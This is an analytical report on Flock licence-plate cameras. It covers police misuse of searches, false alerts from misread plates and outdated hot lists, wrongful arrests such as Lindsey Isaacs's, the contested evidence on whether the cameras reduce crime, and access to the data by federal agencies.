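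The counts probably rose because people started looking for misuse. Many of the newly discovered searches were months or years old, so misuse can't have grown as fast as the counts did. Internal audits found several of the August cases, including ones in Alabama, Illinois and Massachusetts.

How many cases come to light depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them, as Georgia shows. Of the 58 database entries dated August or September in the early-September version, 29 came from Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the country's population. Georgia's police are unlikely to be that much worse than other states' police. Flock is based there, and the state probably has more cameras than most. State law also restricts plate readers to legitimate police investigations, so prosecutors can charge officers who misuse them, as they did with three officers in Savannah. Other states would probably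 record more cases if they had the same law and were as interested in enforcing it.

Flock says misuse is a small fraction of all activity, which is very likely true when measured by searches. If each of the Post's 50 officers had run 600 searches, the total would be 30,000, or 0.25% of the 12 million searches in EFF's collection. That collection covers less than a year and only some agencies. Even if ten times as many officers were misusing the system undetected, the great majority of searches would still be for police work.

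But this measure understates the risk to someone like Bakely. Thousands of routine searches for stolen cars don't make her any safer. Her risk depends more on how many officers misuse the system at least once, and how likely they are to be caught. Some departments that investigated found several offenders. DeKalb County, Georgia, suspended eight officers and fired a sergeant, and at least five employees of the Hall County sheriff's office, also in Georgia, resigned or lost their jobs. These departments may have investigated because they already suspected misuse, so the rate may not be the same elsewhere.

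A random audit would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have done one. Auditors could draw a few hundred searches from each of a few dozen randomly chosen departments and check each against a case file. Hawley asked Flock for a yearly count of its confirmed cases of misuse. In a letter reported in the press around the time of the hearing, the company's chief legal officer replied that Flock does not keep "a single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse" and that its customers decide whether a search was justified and whether to punish anyone.

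That is a fair description of who has the authority, but Flock runs the software that produces the logs and could presumably count how often one user searched the same plate more than 100 times without entering a case number. Some of those searches would be legitimate, such as a long hunt for a fugitive, but the count would still be a better starting point than press reports.

### What Flock has changed

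Flock's main defense is that every search leaves a record. "We're not going to change humans, and humans make bad decisions," Langley told the Post, adding that officers should know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable". Some police chiefs have played down the cases they found. The chief in East Point, Georgia, called one a "one-off", and the chief in Moody, Alabama, who fired an officer, said there had been no victim.

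Langley is right that the logs make abuse traceable. Investigators know about the 60, 300 or 10,000 searches because Flock's system recorded them, whereas an officer who parks outside an ex-wife's house may leave no record. But the abuse was often traced late. Wright searched for five years after leaving his job, and the deputy in Jefferson Parish for several. The Post's investigation led to discipline for two officers whose departments had not done basic oversight, according to *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026).

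In April 2026 Flock introduced its tool for flagging unusual searches, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches outside an officer's working hours. Many of the cases above would fit these patterns. Flock told Hawley that the tool had already identified several cases of misuse, some of which led to arrests. It is probably the company's most useful safeguard, because it doesn't depend on officers describing their own searches honestly. But it was optional at launch, and departments that never read their logs may be the least likely to use it. Someone in the department also has to act on the flags, which is difficult if the chief ran the searches.

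In September, Flock was also working on a feature that would lock out users whose behavior looks abnormal. This would stop a stalker sooner than a report that waits for a supervisor to read it. It would also sometimes lock out a detective working on an active kidnapping case, so its usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises and how quickly someone can restore access.

The offense menu is a weaker remedy. It stops officers from entering reasons like "LMAO", but they can now pick a plausible crime without making one up, and many select "other", according to TechSpot. Tidier logs could make supervision look better without improving it. EFF called the change "a loss for transparency", and it has a point, because the free-text box, though badly kept, was how reporters learned what police were really searching for.

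The case-number requirement, due by the end of 2026, should help more, because it gives a reviewer something to check. A dishonest officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, and the search would go through unless the software or a person compared the plate with the case file. Officers could also start using the emergency bypass routinely. As of early December, the deadline had not arrived, so there were no results to judge.

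Shorter retention does little to prevent this kind of abuse. Steffman allegedly searched repeatedly for more than a year, and someone who checks an ex-partner's car every day needs only the last day's records. Cutting the default retention period to seven days does keep a new snooper from reconstructing months of someone's past movements.

EFF dismissed Flock's August changes as "Too little, too late" and pointed out that the company could rescind them, according to Slashdot's *EFF's Position on Flock Camera Database Searches*. EFF wants police to get a warrant before any search of a particular vehicle's history. A judge could then reject a bad reason before the search took place. The main objections are speed and workload. Fall River's officers alone would have needed about 40 warrants a day for the searches they ran in 2025, unless many of those fell under an exception.

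Senators Katie Britt and Raphael Warnock proposed a more modest form of pressure in a September letter asking the Justice Department to combine camera funding with oversight. The department doesn't supervise local police day to day, but it gives them grants and can attach conditions to some of that money. Regular log reviews and prompt removal of former employees' accounts would be obvious conditions, and neither would require a new camera or a court ruling. Both senators' states have had cases. Warnock represents Georgia, and in Britt's state, Alabama, Lee County fired a deputy in August after an audit. However, grant conditions would not apply to a department that buys its cameras with local money, and only Congress or the states could set rules for those departments.

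## How do the cameras lead police to the wrong driver?

In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one character on an SUV's plate, and police held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The officers were responding to a false alert, not abusing the system, but they apparently hadn't compared the alert with the SUV's actual plate.

The cameras can lead police to the wrong driver in three ways. The software can misread a plate. It can also read the plate correctly but match it to a hot list that is out of date or contains a typing error. Finally, police can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct record. Better cameras would prevent misreads but not the other two errors.

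The Sherwood case comes from the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). By July the institute had found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate readers led police to innocent people, and it has since added more. Machine error caused about a third of the 27, and human error caused the rest. In nearly two-thirds, officers pointed guns before they realized their mistake. The institute worked from press reports and court records, which rarely cover stops that end politely, so the true number of wrongful stops is probably much higher and the share at gunpoint is probably lower.

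### Misread plates in Roseville

Hawley wrote in his August letter that one California police department had found 71 percent of its alerts to be wrong. That department, in Roseville, near Sacramento, reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. It found that the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them and made a correct match in the other 416. The 71 percent includes only misreads, not correctly read plates that should no longer have been on a hot list.

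The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Carscoops (2026), which used records that Business Insider obtained. The software often confused similar characters. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the public-relations firm Red Banyan, lists a 9 read as an 8, a 3 as a 2 and a 1 as a 4. The software misread one resident's plate at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor wrote that the staff now knew the plate by heart.

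Flock says Roseville is unusual because its cameras are older models, mounted higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends. That may well explain part of the problem. But Flock had time to replace or move the cameras. Roseville had complained for years, and in April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

### How a good reader can send mostly false alerts

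Roseville's 71 percent is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Software that rarely makes a mistake can still send mostly false alerts, because so few passing cars are wanted.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a town's cameras scan 1,000,000 cars. Of these, 100 are truly wanted, and the system flags all 100. It also wrongly flags 0.02 percent of the rest:

999,900 × 0.0002 ≈ 200.

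Police receive about 300 alerts, and two in three are false, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent car in 5,000. If 1,000 of the cars were wanted instead of 100, the same system would send about 1,200 alerts, and one in six would be false.

Most misreads don't cause an alert, because the wrong number isn't on any hot list. If the software misread 7 percent of the plates in this example, it would make about 70,000 mistakes, and it would produce the 200 false alerts if only one in 350 of those mistakes matched a listed plate.

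Roseville had about 2.4 false alerts for every correct one, close to the two in the example. The department received only about two of these alerts a day, so its actual rates were probably much lower than the invented ones, but the split between false and correct alerts depends on the ratio between the rates. Even though wanted cars are rare, a more accurate plate reader would have sent fewer false alerts without losing any correct ones. Roseville's cameras also failed to flag some cars that police wanted, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

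### What Flock claims about accuracy

Flock has at various times claimed accuracy of anywhere from 93 to 99 percent, Jalopnik notes. Those two figures could describe the same performance, if the 99 percent refers to characters and the 93 percent to whole plates. But Red Banyan lists other published claims: that Flock detects more than 98 percent of plates, reads more than 96 percent of characters correctly and identifies the issuing state more than 97 percent of the time. For a seven-character plate with independent errors, 96 percent gives

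0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75,

or only three whole plates in four. Flock says its figures apply under "optimal deployment conditions" but has not published how it measured them, so outsiders can't reconcile them.

The company also says that police flag only nine of every million alerts as inaccurate. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify this figure, which is hard to reconcile with Roseville's 1,011 misreads. At that rate, 1,011 misreads would be expected from about 112 million alerts. The figure most likely includes only errors reported to Flock, which would leave out misreads that a dispatcher notices but doesn't report.

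Few independent tests of Flock's cameras exist. IPVM, a research company that tests security cameras, found in 2021 that Flock misread the issuing state on about 10 percent of plates, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. The state matters because two states can issue the same plate number. Flock has had five years to improve its software since, so the result is weak evidence about today's cameras. IPVM wrote in 2024 that it had repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's products over the previous two years, and that Flock had blocked the purchases.

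### Stale hot lists in Los Angeles

Senator Josh Hawley also wrote that Los Angeles police dropped Flock after an audit showed that, in two months, officers had stopped 161 vehicles wrongly flagged as stolen. Hawley misdescribed the number, which comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026).

The inspector general studied alerts from August and September 2025. Only Axon's software recorded what officers did after an alert, so the figures cover Axon's patrol-car cameras but not Flock's pole cameras. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but later investigation found that the car was not stolen, so the error was in the hot list. The inspector general did not report that officers stopped all 161 cars. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent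 People* spread that claim, and The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* then attributed the errors to Flock.

A car can easily stay on a hot list for too long. In California, a stolen car's plate remains in the state database until the agency that entered it removes it. Entries in the Los Angeles County sheriff's own list never expire automatically, while those that city police add by hand expire after three days. An owner can therefore be driving a recovered car that police computers still show as stolen. The department blamed the 161 cases mostly on other agencies and owners who were slow to clear plates.

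The inspector general cautioned that the records were too incomplete to measure outcomes accurately. The alerts involved 5,911 different plates, and for 4,575 of them officers took no action or recorded none. The 161 make up less than 3 percent of all the plates, but the true error rate could be well above that, since nobody knows how many of those 4,575 cars were really stolen. Some coverage put the error rate at about one in three. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes the calculation, which divides the 161 by the sum of 161 and 337, the number of stolen cars recovered, and leaves out all the other plates.

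Los Angeles let its Flock agreement lapse in July 2026, mainly because of a dispute over who controls the data. Fortune (2026) reported that the department was renegotiating less than a week after announcing the lapse.

Typing errors also lead police to the wrong driver. A court clerk in Gilpin County, Colorado, entered the wrong plate on a warrant, and police then repeatedly stopped Kyle Dausman, whose plate was similar to the right one. His local police could not remove him from the state database, according to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*.

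Langley has blamed the FBI's wanted-vehicle database for such problems, complaining of "how archaic its structure is". Flock can't clear a stale police record, as he says, but it does decide how loosely its software matches plates. Looser matching catches more wanted cars but also flags more innocent drivers. In Minnesota, police tracked car reviewer Joel Feder for days and then stopped him because a California department had listed his test car's plate as stolen. The incomplete entry read 34 DTM, while the car's plate was 34 10 DTM. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Flock's explanation that police want alerts for partial matches because they sometimes have only part of a number. The company trains officers to compare the full plates themselves.

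### Lindsey Isaacs and the wrong Durango

Lindsey Isaacs, who testified at Hawley's hearing, went to jail after a camera correctly recorded her car. On the night of October 4, 2025, a speeding Dodge Durango hit a motorcycle and a Ford Focus on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida. The crash killed the motorcyclist, Joaquin Deno, and a couple in another car, Jorge and Nancy Salinas. The Durango's driver left the scene.

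According to the Florida Highway Patrol's arrest affidavit, as summarized by FlaglerLive, a plate reader recorded Isaacs's black Durango at 9:51 p.m., three miles west of the crash site and traveling toward it. The crash happened at 9:53, so he would have had to average 90 miles an hour to get there in time. A witness said the Durango that caused the crash was going 100 miles an hour or more, so the times did not rule Isaacs out. But the plate reader showed only that a car of the right model was on the right road shortly before the crash.

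Troopers had other reasons to suspect Isaacs. Their main witness, Justin Eiland, thought the Durango was black. Sheriff's deputies who examined Isaacs's car said damage on its left side matched the Focus. Isaacs told troopers she hadn't gone out after 6:30 that evening, but according to the affidavit, shop video showed her getting into the car at 8:20. The discrepancy probably made her look guilty, but it wasn't evidence that her car had hit anything.

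Stronger evidence pointed to another woman's car. A 911 caller described a maroon Durango and gave a partial plate number that matched Alisa Montalvo's car, not Isaacs's. Another witness had Montalvo's full plate number. Isaacs's arrest report mentions neither, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*, which examined the court records. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported that investigators also found maroon paint on the struck car.

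The highway patrol kept Isaacs's car for six months and then arrested her on April 16, 2026, on eight felony counts. Figueroa reported that Isaacs told the Senate she spent three days in solitary confinement and ten in another maximum-security unit. Prosecutors then noticed discrepancies and asked a specialist crash team to review the case. The team found no crash damage on her car.

On May 22, five weeks after her arrest, prosecutors formally declined to charge her. Hawley's letter says the charges ended "seven months later", but that is roughly the time since the crash. Police arrested Montalvo on the night of May 22. Investigators say that her Durango was going 112 miles an hour five seconds before its airbags deployed, and that she paid for repairs to hide the damage. She faces nine charges, including three of vehicular homicide.

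ClickOrlando's *Wrong Woman Jailed in Deadly I-4 Hit-and-Run* (2026) cites a later affidavit that attributes the mistake to the dark road, where witnesses could easily have taken a maroon car for a black one. That explains what Eiland thought he saw, but not why the arrest report left out the caller who got the color right.

The camera photographed Isaacs's car and recorded its plate correctly, but several accounts blame the camera. The Institute for Justice lists her under a headline about "AI License Plate Camera Errors", and *Flock Announces Security Changes To Cameras After Backlash* (2026) says that a camera alert flagged her car. Hawley more accurately described a search of the network for a vehicle description. In September, Reason said that Flock led police to the wrong woman and that police "ignored the other evidence and jailed her".

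That seems fair, because a search for a common model on a busy highway will often find some car that fits, and investigators who have a suspect early may stop looking for others. Without the network, troopers might have started with the partial plate, which would have led them to Montalvo.

San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in November 2025 when they arrested Hugo Parra, a passenger in a similar car. He spent about a month in jail. Police could have cleared him with Flock's record, which had placed the car he was in five miles away at the time of the crime. Parra is now suing, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026).

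### Checking an alert before a stop

Under Flock Safety's policy, users "should confirm" the software's reading before acting on an alert or search. Whether officers must do so depends on their department and state. Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky require it by law, according to Red Banyan, and California does not. Los Angeles police policy requires officers to "attempt to verify" the information before a stop.

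Roseville's rules are stricter. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate, then asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer who finds the car reads the plate by eye and repeats it to the dispatcher. Police may stop the car only after the department confirms that the violation is still active. The visual checks catch misreads, and checking with the other agency catches outdated entries if that agency has kept its records current. The department says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

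In April 2024, a camera misread a 7 as a 2 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate. Toledo police acted on the error, holding him at gunpoint, setting a dog on him and jailing him for several hours. He later received a $35,000 settlement.

These checks take time, and a stolen car may be gone before a dispatcher gets an answer. But skipping them is dangerous, because officers often treat an alert as a sign of an armed suspect. In Los Angeles they may call for backup and a helicopter, draw their weapons and order everyone out of the car. Wrongful stops may also be common where departments don't check thoroughly. The Institute for Justice found only one place that regularly published such errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

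Roseville's checks would not have protected Isaacs, because the plate in the record was hers. Troopers needed to compare the record with the paint on the struck car and the 911 caller's partial plate, and to tell the judge who signed the arrest warrant about any evidence that didn't fit.

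## How much do the cameras help to solve crime?

Police defend the cameras by citing cases in which they used a record to find the right person. In Aurora, Colorado, someone in a white SUV shot at four men at a gas station. Witnesses could not give the plate, make or model, so detectives searched Flock's records by description, place and time. Sergeant Dominic Marziano told state senators in 2026 that the work took more than four days and gave police enough evidence to obtain warrants, Colorado Newsline reported.

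A live alert from Flock's cameras helped San Francisco police arrest three suspects, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Police Using New Technology*. After the cameras alerted officers to a suspect vehicle, a police drone filmed a car burglary in progress and followed the vehicle. Officers disabled the vehicle, made the arrests and returned the stolen property.

Police also use the network to follow people across town and county lines. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used it to find the car of a man wanted on an arrest warrant, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. The results also showed his trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and deputies cited those trips to justify searching the car for drugs.

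Supporters of the cameras also often cite missing-persons cases. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, says the cameras have helped solve 172 missing-persons cases and 15 murders since 2024, according to Jewish World Review. Senator Katie Britt told the September hearing that cameras had saved people in danger in Alabama, but she does not appear to have named a case.

Such cases show that the cameras sometimes help, but not how often, or whether police would have solved the cases anyway. Local statistics can also be unreliable. Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025) reports that police recovered stolen cars 30 percent faster, in an average of 15.3 hours, down from nearly 50. But that would be a drop of almost 70 percent. Cutting the time by 15.3 hours would be a drop of about 30 percent, so someone probably mistook the reduction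 for the new average.

### Flock's estimates

In February 2024 Flock said that it helped solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) put the total at over 700,000 crimes a year, an estimate the company made by applying its study's method to all its customers. Two Flock employees wrote the study and consulted two academics, Johnny Nhan and Richard Helfers, according to IPVM's *Flock Exploiting the Use of Academics in Study, Reports 404 Media*.

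Nhan soon distanced himself from it. In 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, he said he "would have done things much differently". He had also changed his plans for further research on Flock because he found the information police departments collect "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis.

Flock's newer estimate uses a different denominator. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) says the company's technology assisted in 20 percent of *cleared* cases in places that use it. Police clear a case by arresting someone, or by closing it for a reason such as the suspect's death. Although 20 percent sounds like twice the old figure, it implies much less. Flock estimates that its customers' jurisdictions have a little over 40 percent of US crime, and it acknowledges that most reported crimes go unsolved. Even if police cleared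 half of them, Flock's share of all reported crime would be only about

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.04,

or 4 percent. This leaves out help that customers gave to other departments, but it is still hard to reconcile with the 10 percent Flock claimed two years earlier, when its network was smaller.

The 20 percent figure comes from a survey of Flock's police customers, which nearly 700 agencies in 43 states answered. Agencies that track Flock's results sent counts, and the rest estimated a percentage. For the clearance figure, Flock started with 307 agencies' estimates of the share of crime they solved with its help. It weighted them using FBI crime and clearance data, so that large departments counted for more, and extended the result to all its customers. The weighting is sensible, but many of the underlying numbers are police departments' guesses. Flock checked that the respondents matched its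 customers in population size, but satisfied customers may still have been more likely to reply. The survey also covered drones and gunshot detectors, so it doesn't measure plate readers alone.

Flock reached its figure of a million investigations by starting with the 20 percent and adding leads in unsolved cases, help to neighboring departments and other uses. It checked the total against its search volume, but calls such figures "directional estimates rather than audited totals". *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, also presents the million as the company's own estimate.

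For missing people, Flock projected the survey answers onto all its customers in two ways, which gave estimates of 9,900 and 11,900. Repeated resampling of the answers gave a range of 8,000 to 19,600, which reflects chance differences in which agencies were in the sample. The range doesn't correct for agencies that count generously or for people who would have come home anyway.

All these estimates depend on what "assisted" means. A detective may run a plate search in a case that a doorbell video has already solved, and the department can still count the case as "assisted" by Flock. To learn what the cameras add, researchers have to compare places that have them with similar places that don't.

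### Atlanta and San Francisco

In February 2026 Langley wrote that an Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides the previous year using Flock. But Atlanta's homicide clearance rate fell from 53.4 percent in 2021 to 48 percent in 2025, according to FBI data cited in the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). The clearance rate for car theft barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.2 percent. Atlanta's police chief had announced a homicide clearance rate of 77.55 percent for 2025, and the department did not answer the outlet's questions about why this differed from the FBI figure.

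The Atlanta figures are weak evidence against Flock. The eightfold growth the outlet describes was in a program that links many kinds of cameras, including home doorbells. Nobody has published a yearly count of the city's plate readers. A wave of Kia thefts also pushed the clearance rate for car theft down to 3.9 percent in 2024.

Flock's cameras may have helped to sustain the decline in San Francisco's car crime, but they can't have started it. Car thefts fell by almost 59 percent between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2026, and break-ins by more than 82 percent, according to an NPR analysis quoted in Slashdot's *San Francisco's Car Crime Has Plunged. How Much Credit Does Flock Deserve?* (2026). GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026) dates the sharp fall in break-ins to September 2023, when the city began a crackdown on organized crews and dealers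 in stolen goods. Property crime was already down 33 percent from the year before when the city had installed only 100 of its 400 planned Flock cameras, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco’s New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*.

### Earlier studies of smaller systems

The two strongest experiments are more than a decade old and tested plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, Lum and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 15 of 30 hot spots in two neighboring jurisdictions to patrols with readers. They found no significant effect on crime in general or on car crime. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2012) also ran a randomized trial, reported in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*. The readers led to more arrests and more recovered cars but did not reduce vehicle theft.

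In 2019, Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum studied a large network of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the Reason Foundation points out that the researchers could no longer distinguish this improvement from chance once they accounted for other differences between cases. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* cites the same study as evidence that the readers may raise the share of crimes that police solve under certain conditions, though the adjusted result deserves more weight.

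Andrew Wheeler and Scott Phillips evaluated roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, in 2017. A simple before-and-after comparison showed a fall in violent crime, but a comparison that adjusted for the seasons showed a rise. None of these studies covers a network like Flock's current one, which has shared records and lets users search by description.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Atlantic City, New Jersey, is an unusually good place to test fixed cameras because it lies on an island, and the police put readers on every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) tracked crime before and after and found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes, but no drop in violent crime overall. Police also solved a larger share of shootings, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The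 study had no comparison group, and the city started another anti-crime program in the same month, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two.

The largest study so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. They compared changes in car theft in the jurisdictions of 216 agencies that installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with changes in those of agencies without cameras. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says the company supplied the installation data but did not fund or shape the research.

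Mourtgos and Adams estimated that car theft fell by 11 percent in the year after the cameras arrived. The share of car thefts that police cleared by arrest rose by 15.9 percent. Applied to the 2023 national rate of 8.2 percent, that relative increase would mean about 13 more cleared cases for every 1,000 thefts. The typical recovered car came back about six hours sooner, but there was no detectable improvement in recoveries of stolen cars overall.

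This last result seems to conflict with Flock's survey, in which 42 percent of agencies said Flock was involved in at least half of their recoveries. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams explain that owners find many stolen cars themselves, and that others turn up abandoned or crashed. Flock may well play a part in many recoveries that would have happened without it.

In *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, West (2026) argues that the paper doesn't establish that the cameras caused the changes. The comparison is valid only if both groups of agencies would have had the same trends without the cameras. But in the agencies that bought cameras, arrest rates began rising three months before installation, and thefts were already falling in the four months before, relative to the other agencies. A department worried about car theft may have launched a broader campaign and bought cameras as part of it. West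 works for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against the cameras, but these objections are based on the paper's own tables.

The 11 percent also depends on giving more weight to agencies with more car theft. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) reports that the paper shows no significant change in thefts if agencies are weighted equally or by population. Flock takes this to mean that cameras help most where theft is worst. That could be right, but departments that buy cameras when theft peaks would often see it fall afterwards even without them.

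Comparing car theft with other property crime gives a better estimate, because the two groups of agencies had followed similar trends on that measure before the cameras arrived. This comparison shows a relative fall of 5.2 percent in car theft. A modest reduction in car theft therefore seems more likely than not. The paper did not examine violent crime, and most agencies in the study had small systems, with a median of 23 cameras after a year.

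Even a small benefit could justify the price of a camera. Wheeler (2026), in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, calls the evidence on crime reduction "pretty meh" but still thinks the cameras are a good investment. He estimates that a camera costs under $3,000 and that its help in solving one case is worth $500 or more, so helping to solve six cases would cover the cost. He admits that the estimate is rough, and it does not account for lost privacy.

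### What police would lose under tighter rules

The best-supported benefit of the cameras, a fall in theft, could largely remain even if records were deleted quickly and police needed a warrant to search past records, because stolen-car alerts don't depend on stored data. But nobody appears to have measured how much of the fall comes from alerts alone.

Police looking for a missing person may also need records from the last few hours. Keeping records for seven days would usually be enough for that, provided police could search them immediately.

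Warrant requirements and short limits on data retention would most hinder investigations like Aurora's, in which police begin without a plate or a suspect. Marziano said detectives "would never have had enough specificity to obtain a warrant" before their search, and that the data would have been gone under the four-day limit first proposed in Colorado. Legislators later lengthened that limit to 30 days. His claim about warrants is less certain. Police knew the place, the time and the color of the SUV, and a judge might authorize a search on that basis, but courts have not fully settled how specific such a warrant must be.

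Langley says police run over 90 percent of searches without a full plate within a week, which suggests that most such searches would still be possible if records were deleted after seven days. The rest could include serious cases in which a witness comes forward late. Wheeler opposes short retention for this reason. He would keep records longer and require a warrant to search them, arguing that deleting data weakens legitimate investigations without preventing illegal searches.

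The evidence for national sharing is weaker than the evidence for sharing among neighbors. More than three-quarters of the agencies in Flock's survey said they help neighboring departments at least monthly. According to the Atlanta Community Press Collective, Flock claimed in 2024 that adding 20 customers within 50 kilometers of an agency would raise that agency's clearance rate by 1 percent. Even if that correlation reflects a real effect, it supports only a regional network. A fugitive can drive much farther than 50 kilometers, but a shared hot list could alert police in another state without giving them access to every driver's past movements.

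Colorado officials disagree about how much a warrant requirement would slow police down. State senator Judy Amabile says officers can request a warrant online at any hour and mostly get an answer within a couple of hours. Todd Reeves, deputy police chief in Arvada, says it sometimes takes up to ten days, according to CBS News' *Debate over police surveillance and Flock cameras moves to Colorado State Capitol*. Both could be right, since Amabile was describing the usual wait and Reeves the longest. If records were kept for only seven days, they would be deleted before a ten-day wait ended, but a law could let police preserve the relevant ones while a judge considers the request. A suspect might still get away in the meantime.

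The Institute for Justice's model law exempts stolen vehicles, emergencies and location records from the previous 24 hours. Those exemptions support Alasdair Whitney's assurance to the senators that police could still find missing children and stolen cars. Cases like Aurora's are harder because the emergency has passed and detectives need older records to work out who they are looking for.

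## Who besides local police can reach the data, and how well is it protected?

A drug task force in Brookfield, Missouri, a town of about 4,000 people, searched Flock for one vehicle's past locations and gave the reason "ICE detainer". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) issues detainers to ask local police to hold someone until its agents arrive. According to van Pelt, the log shows that the search covered 25,263 networks, compared with about 6,400 in other logs. The larger number probably includes many shops and homeowners' associations. Have I Been Flocked's *The Spread of Flock Surveillance* found only 5,796 agencies in logs from December 2021 to about April 2025, and most private customers never appear in those logs.

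Departments choose whether to join National Lookup. A department that joins relies on thousands of others to search only for proper reasons, and on officers in other states to respect its own state's limits on helping immigration agents.

### Local officers searching for ICE

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local police were searching the network on behalf of immigration agents. Its reporters examined a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches over about a year that local and state officers had run for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose. Some of these may not have helped ICE, because the reporters counted them based only on the reason the officer typed. The count also misses any immigration search for which the officer typed "investigation".

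Figueroa notes that Flock denies having a contract with ICE. That is compatible with 404 Media's report, because an agent can ask a local officer for a favor without a contract or a login. Flock left it to departments and state law to decide whether officers could do such favors. Illinois has barred its police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement since 2024, but many of the officers in Danville's log worked in other states.

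In 2025 Senator Ron Wyden persuaded Flock to add a filter to block outside searches of Oregon's cameras if the stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion. By October he had concluded the filter was useless, because an officer could get past it by entering a generic reason. He wrote to Langley that abuse of the network was inevitable and advised local officials to remove the cameras.

Flock's newer offense filter should stop officers who openly search for immigration purposes, but not an officer who picks a different offense from the menu. Local officers can therefore still search on ICE's behalf. They can do so openly where their state and the camera owners allow it. Elsewhere, they run little risk of discovery unless somebody checks the search log against case files.

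### Accounts for federal agencies

Some federal officers had their own access. In August 2025 Flock acknowledged that it had run pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, which it said were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. In his October letter, Wyden wrote that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service also had access. Flock's denial of a contract with ICE, even if accurate, omitted the pilot program with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, which its customers would have wanted to know about.

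UWCHR found that at least eight police agencies in Washington State shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol during 2025. The Border Patrol also appeared to have had access to the cameras of at least ten departments that had not explicitly agreed to it. The second finding is worse for Flock, because the company tells customers that they control who sees their data.

Flock paused the pilots in August 2025. It has since maintained that federal agencies can search a department's cameras only if the department opts in, according to Particle.news' *FBI Seeks Nationwide Access to License Plate Reader Networks*.

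### The FBI's planned purchase

On May 14, 2026, the FBI asked companies to bid for contracts that would give its agents plate-reader data from the whole country in "near real time". Cox (2026), in *The FBI Wants to Buy Nationwide Access to License Plate Readers*, named Flock and Motorola as the most likely bidders. The FBI divided the country into six regions and budgeted $6 million for each, or $36 million in all. The FBI may choose one or two vendors per region, for up to five years, according to *FBI plans tracking system that taps into license plate cameras across US*.

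Agents would use a website to search by full or partial plate, make, model, date and place. They would also receive alerts and see maps of where coverage is densest. The cameras must cover 75 percent of locations across the regions, according to the news site SOFX.

The purchase would give the FBI standing access, which its director, Kash Patel, told senators in September it did not have. It would also be cheap, because towns, shops and homeowners' associations have already paid for most of what the bureau wants to use. At Wheeler's estimate of roughly $3,000 per camera, 120,000 cameras would cost about $360 million, ten times the FBI's budget for the purchase.

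If Flock wins a contract, its own rules should limit what it can deliver, because it would have to persuade thousands of departments to opt in while many of them face residents angry about federal access. Motorola has an advantage because its scans from cameras on private vehicles don't depend on a town's consent. Federal agencies already use Motorola's network heavily. Katz-Lacabe (2026), in *Federal Agencies Accessing Motorola License Plate Reader Data*, used records from dozens of California police agencies to count at least 55 federal agencies with access to data from Motorola readers, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Marshals Service. A town that leaves Flock for Motorola to keep federal agents out may therefore let them in instead.

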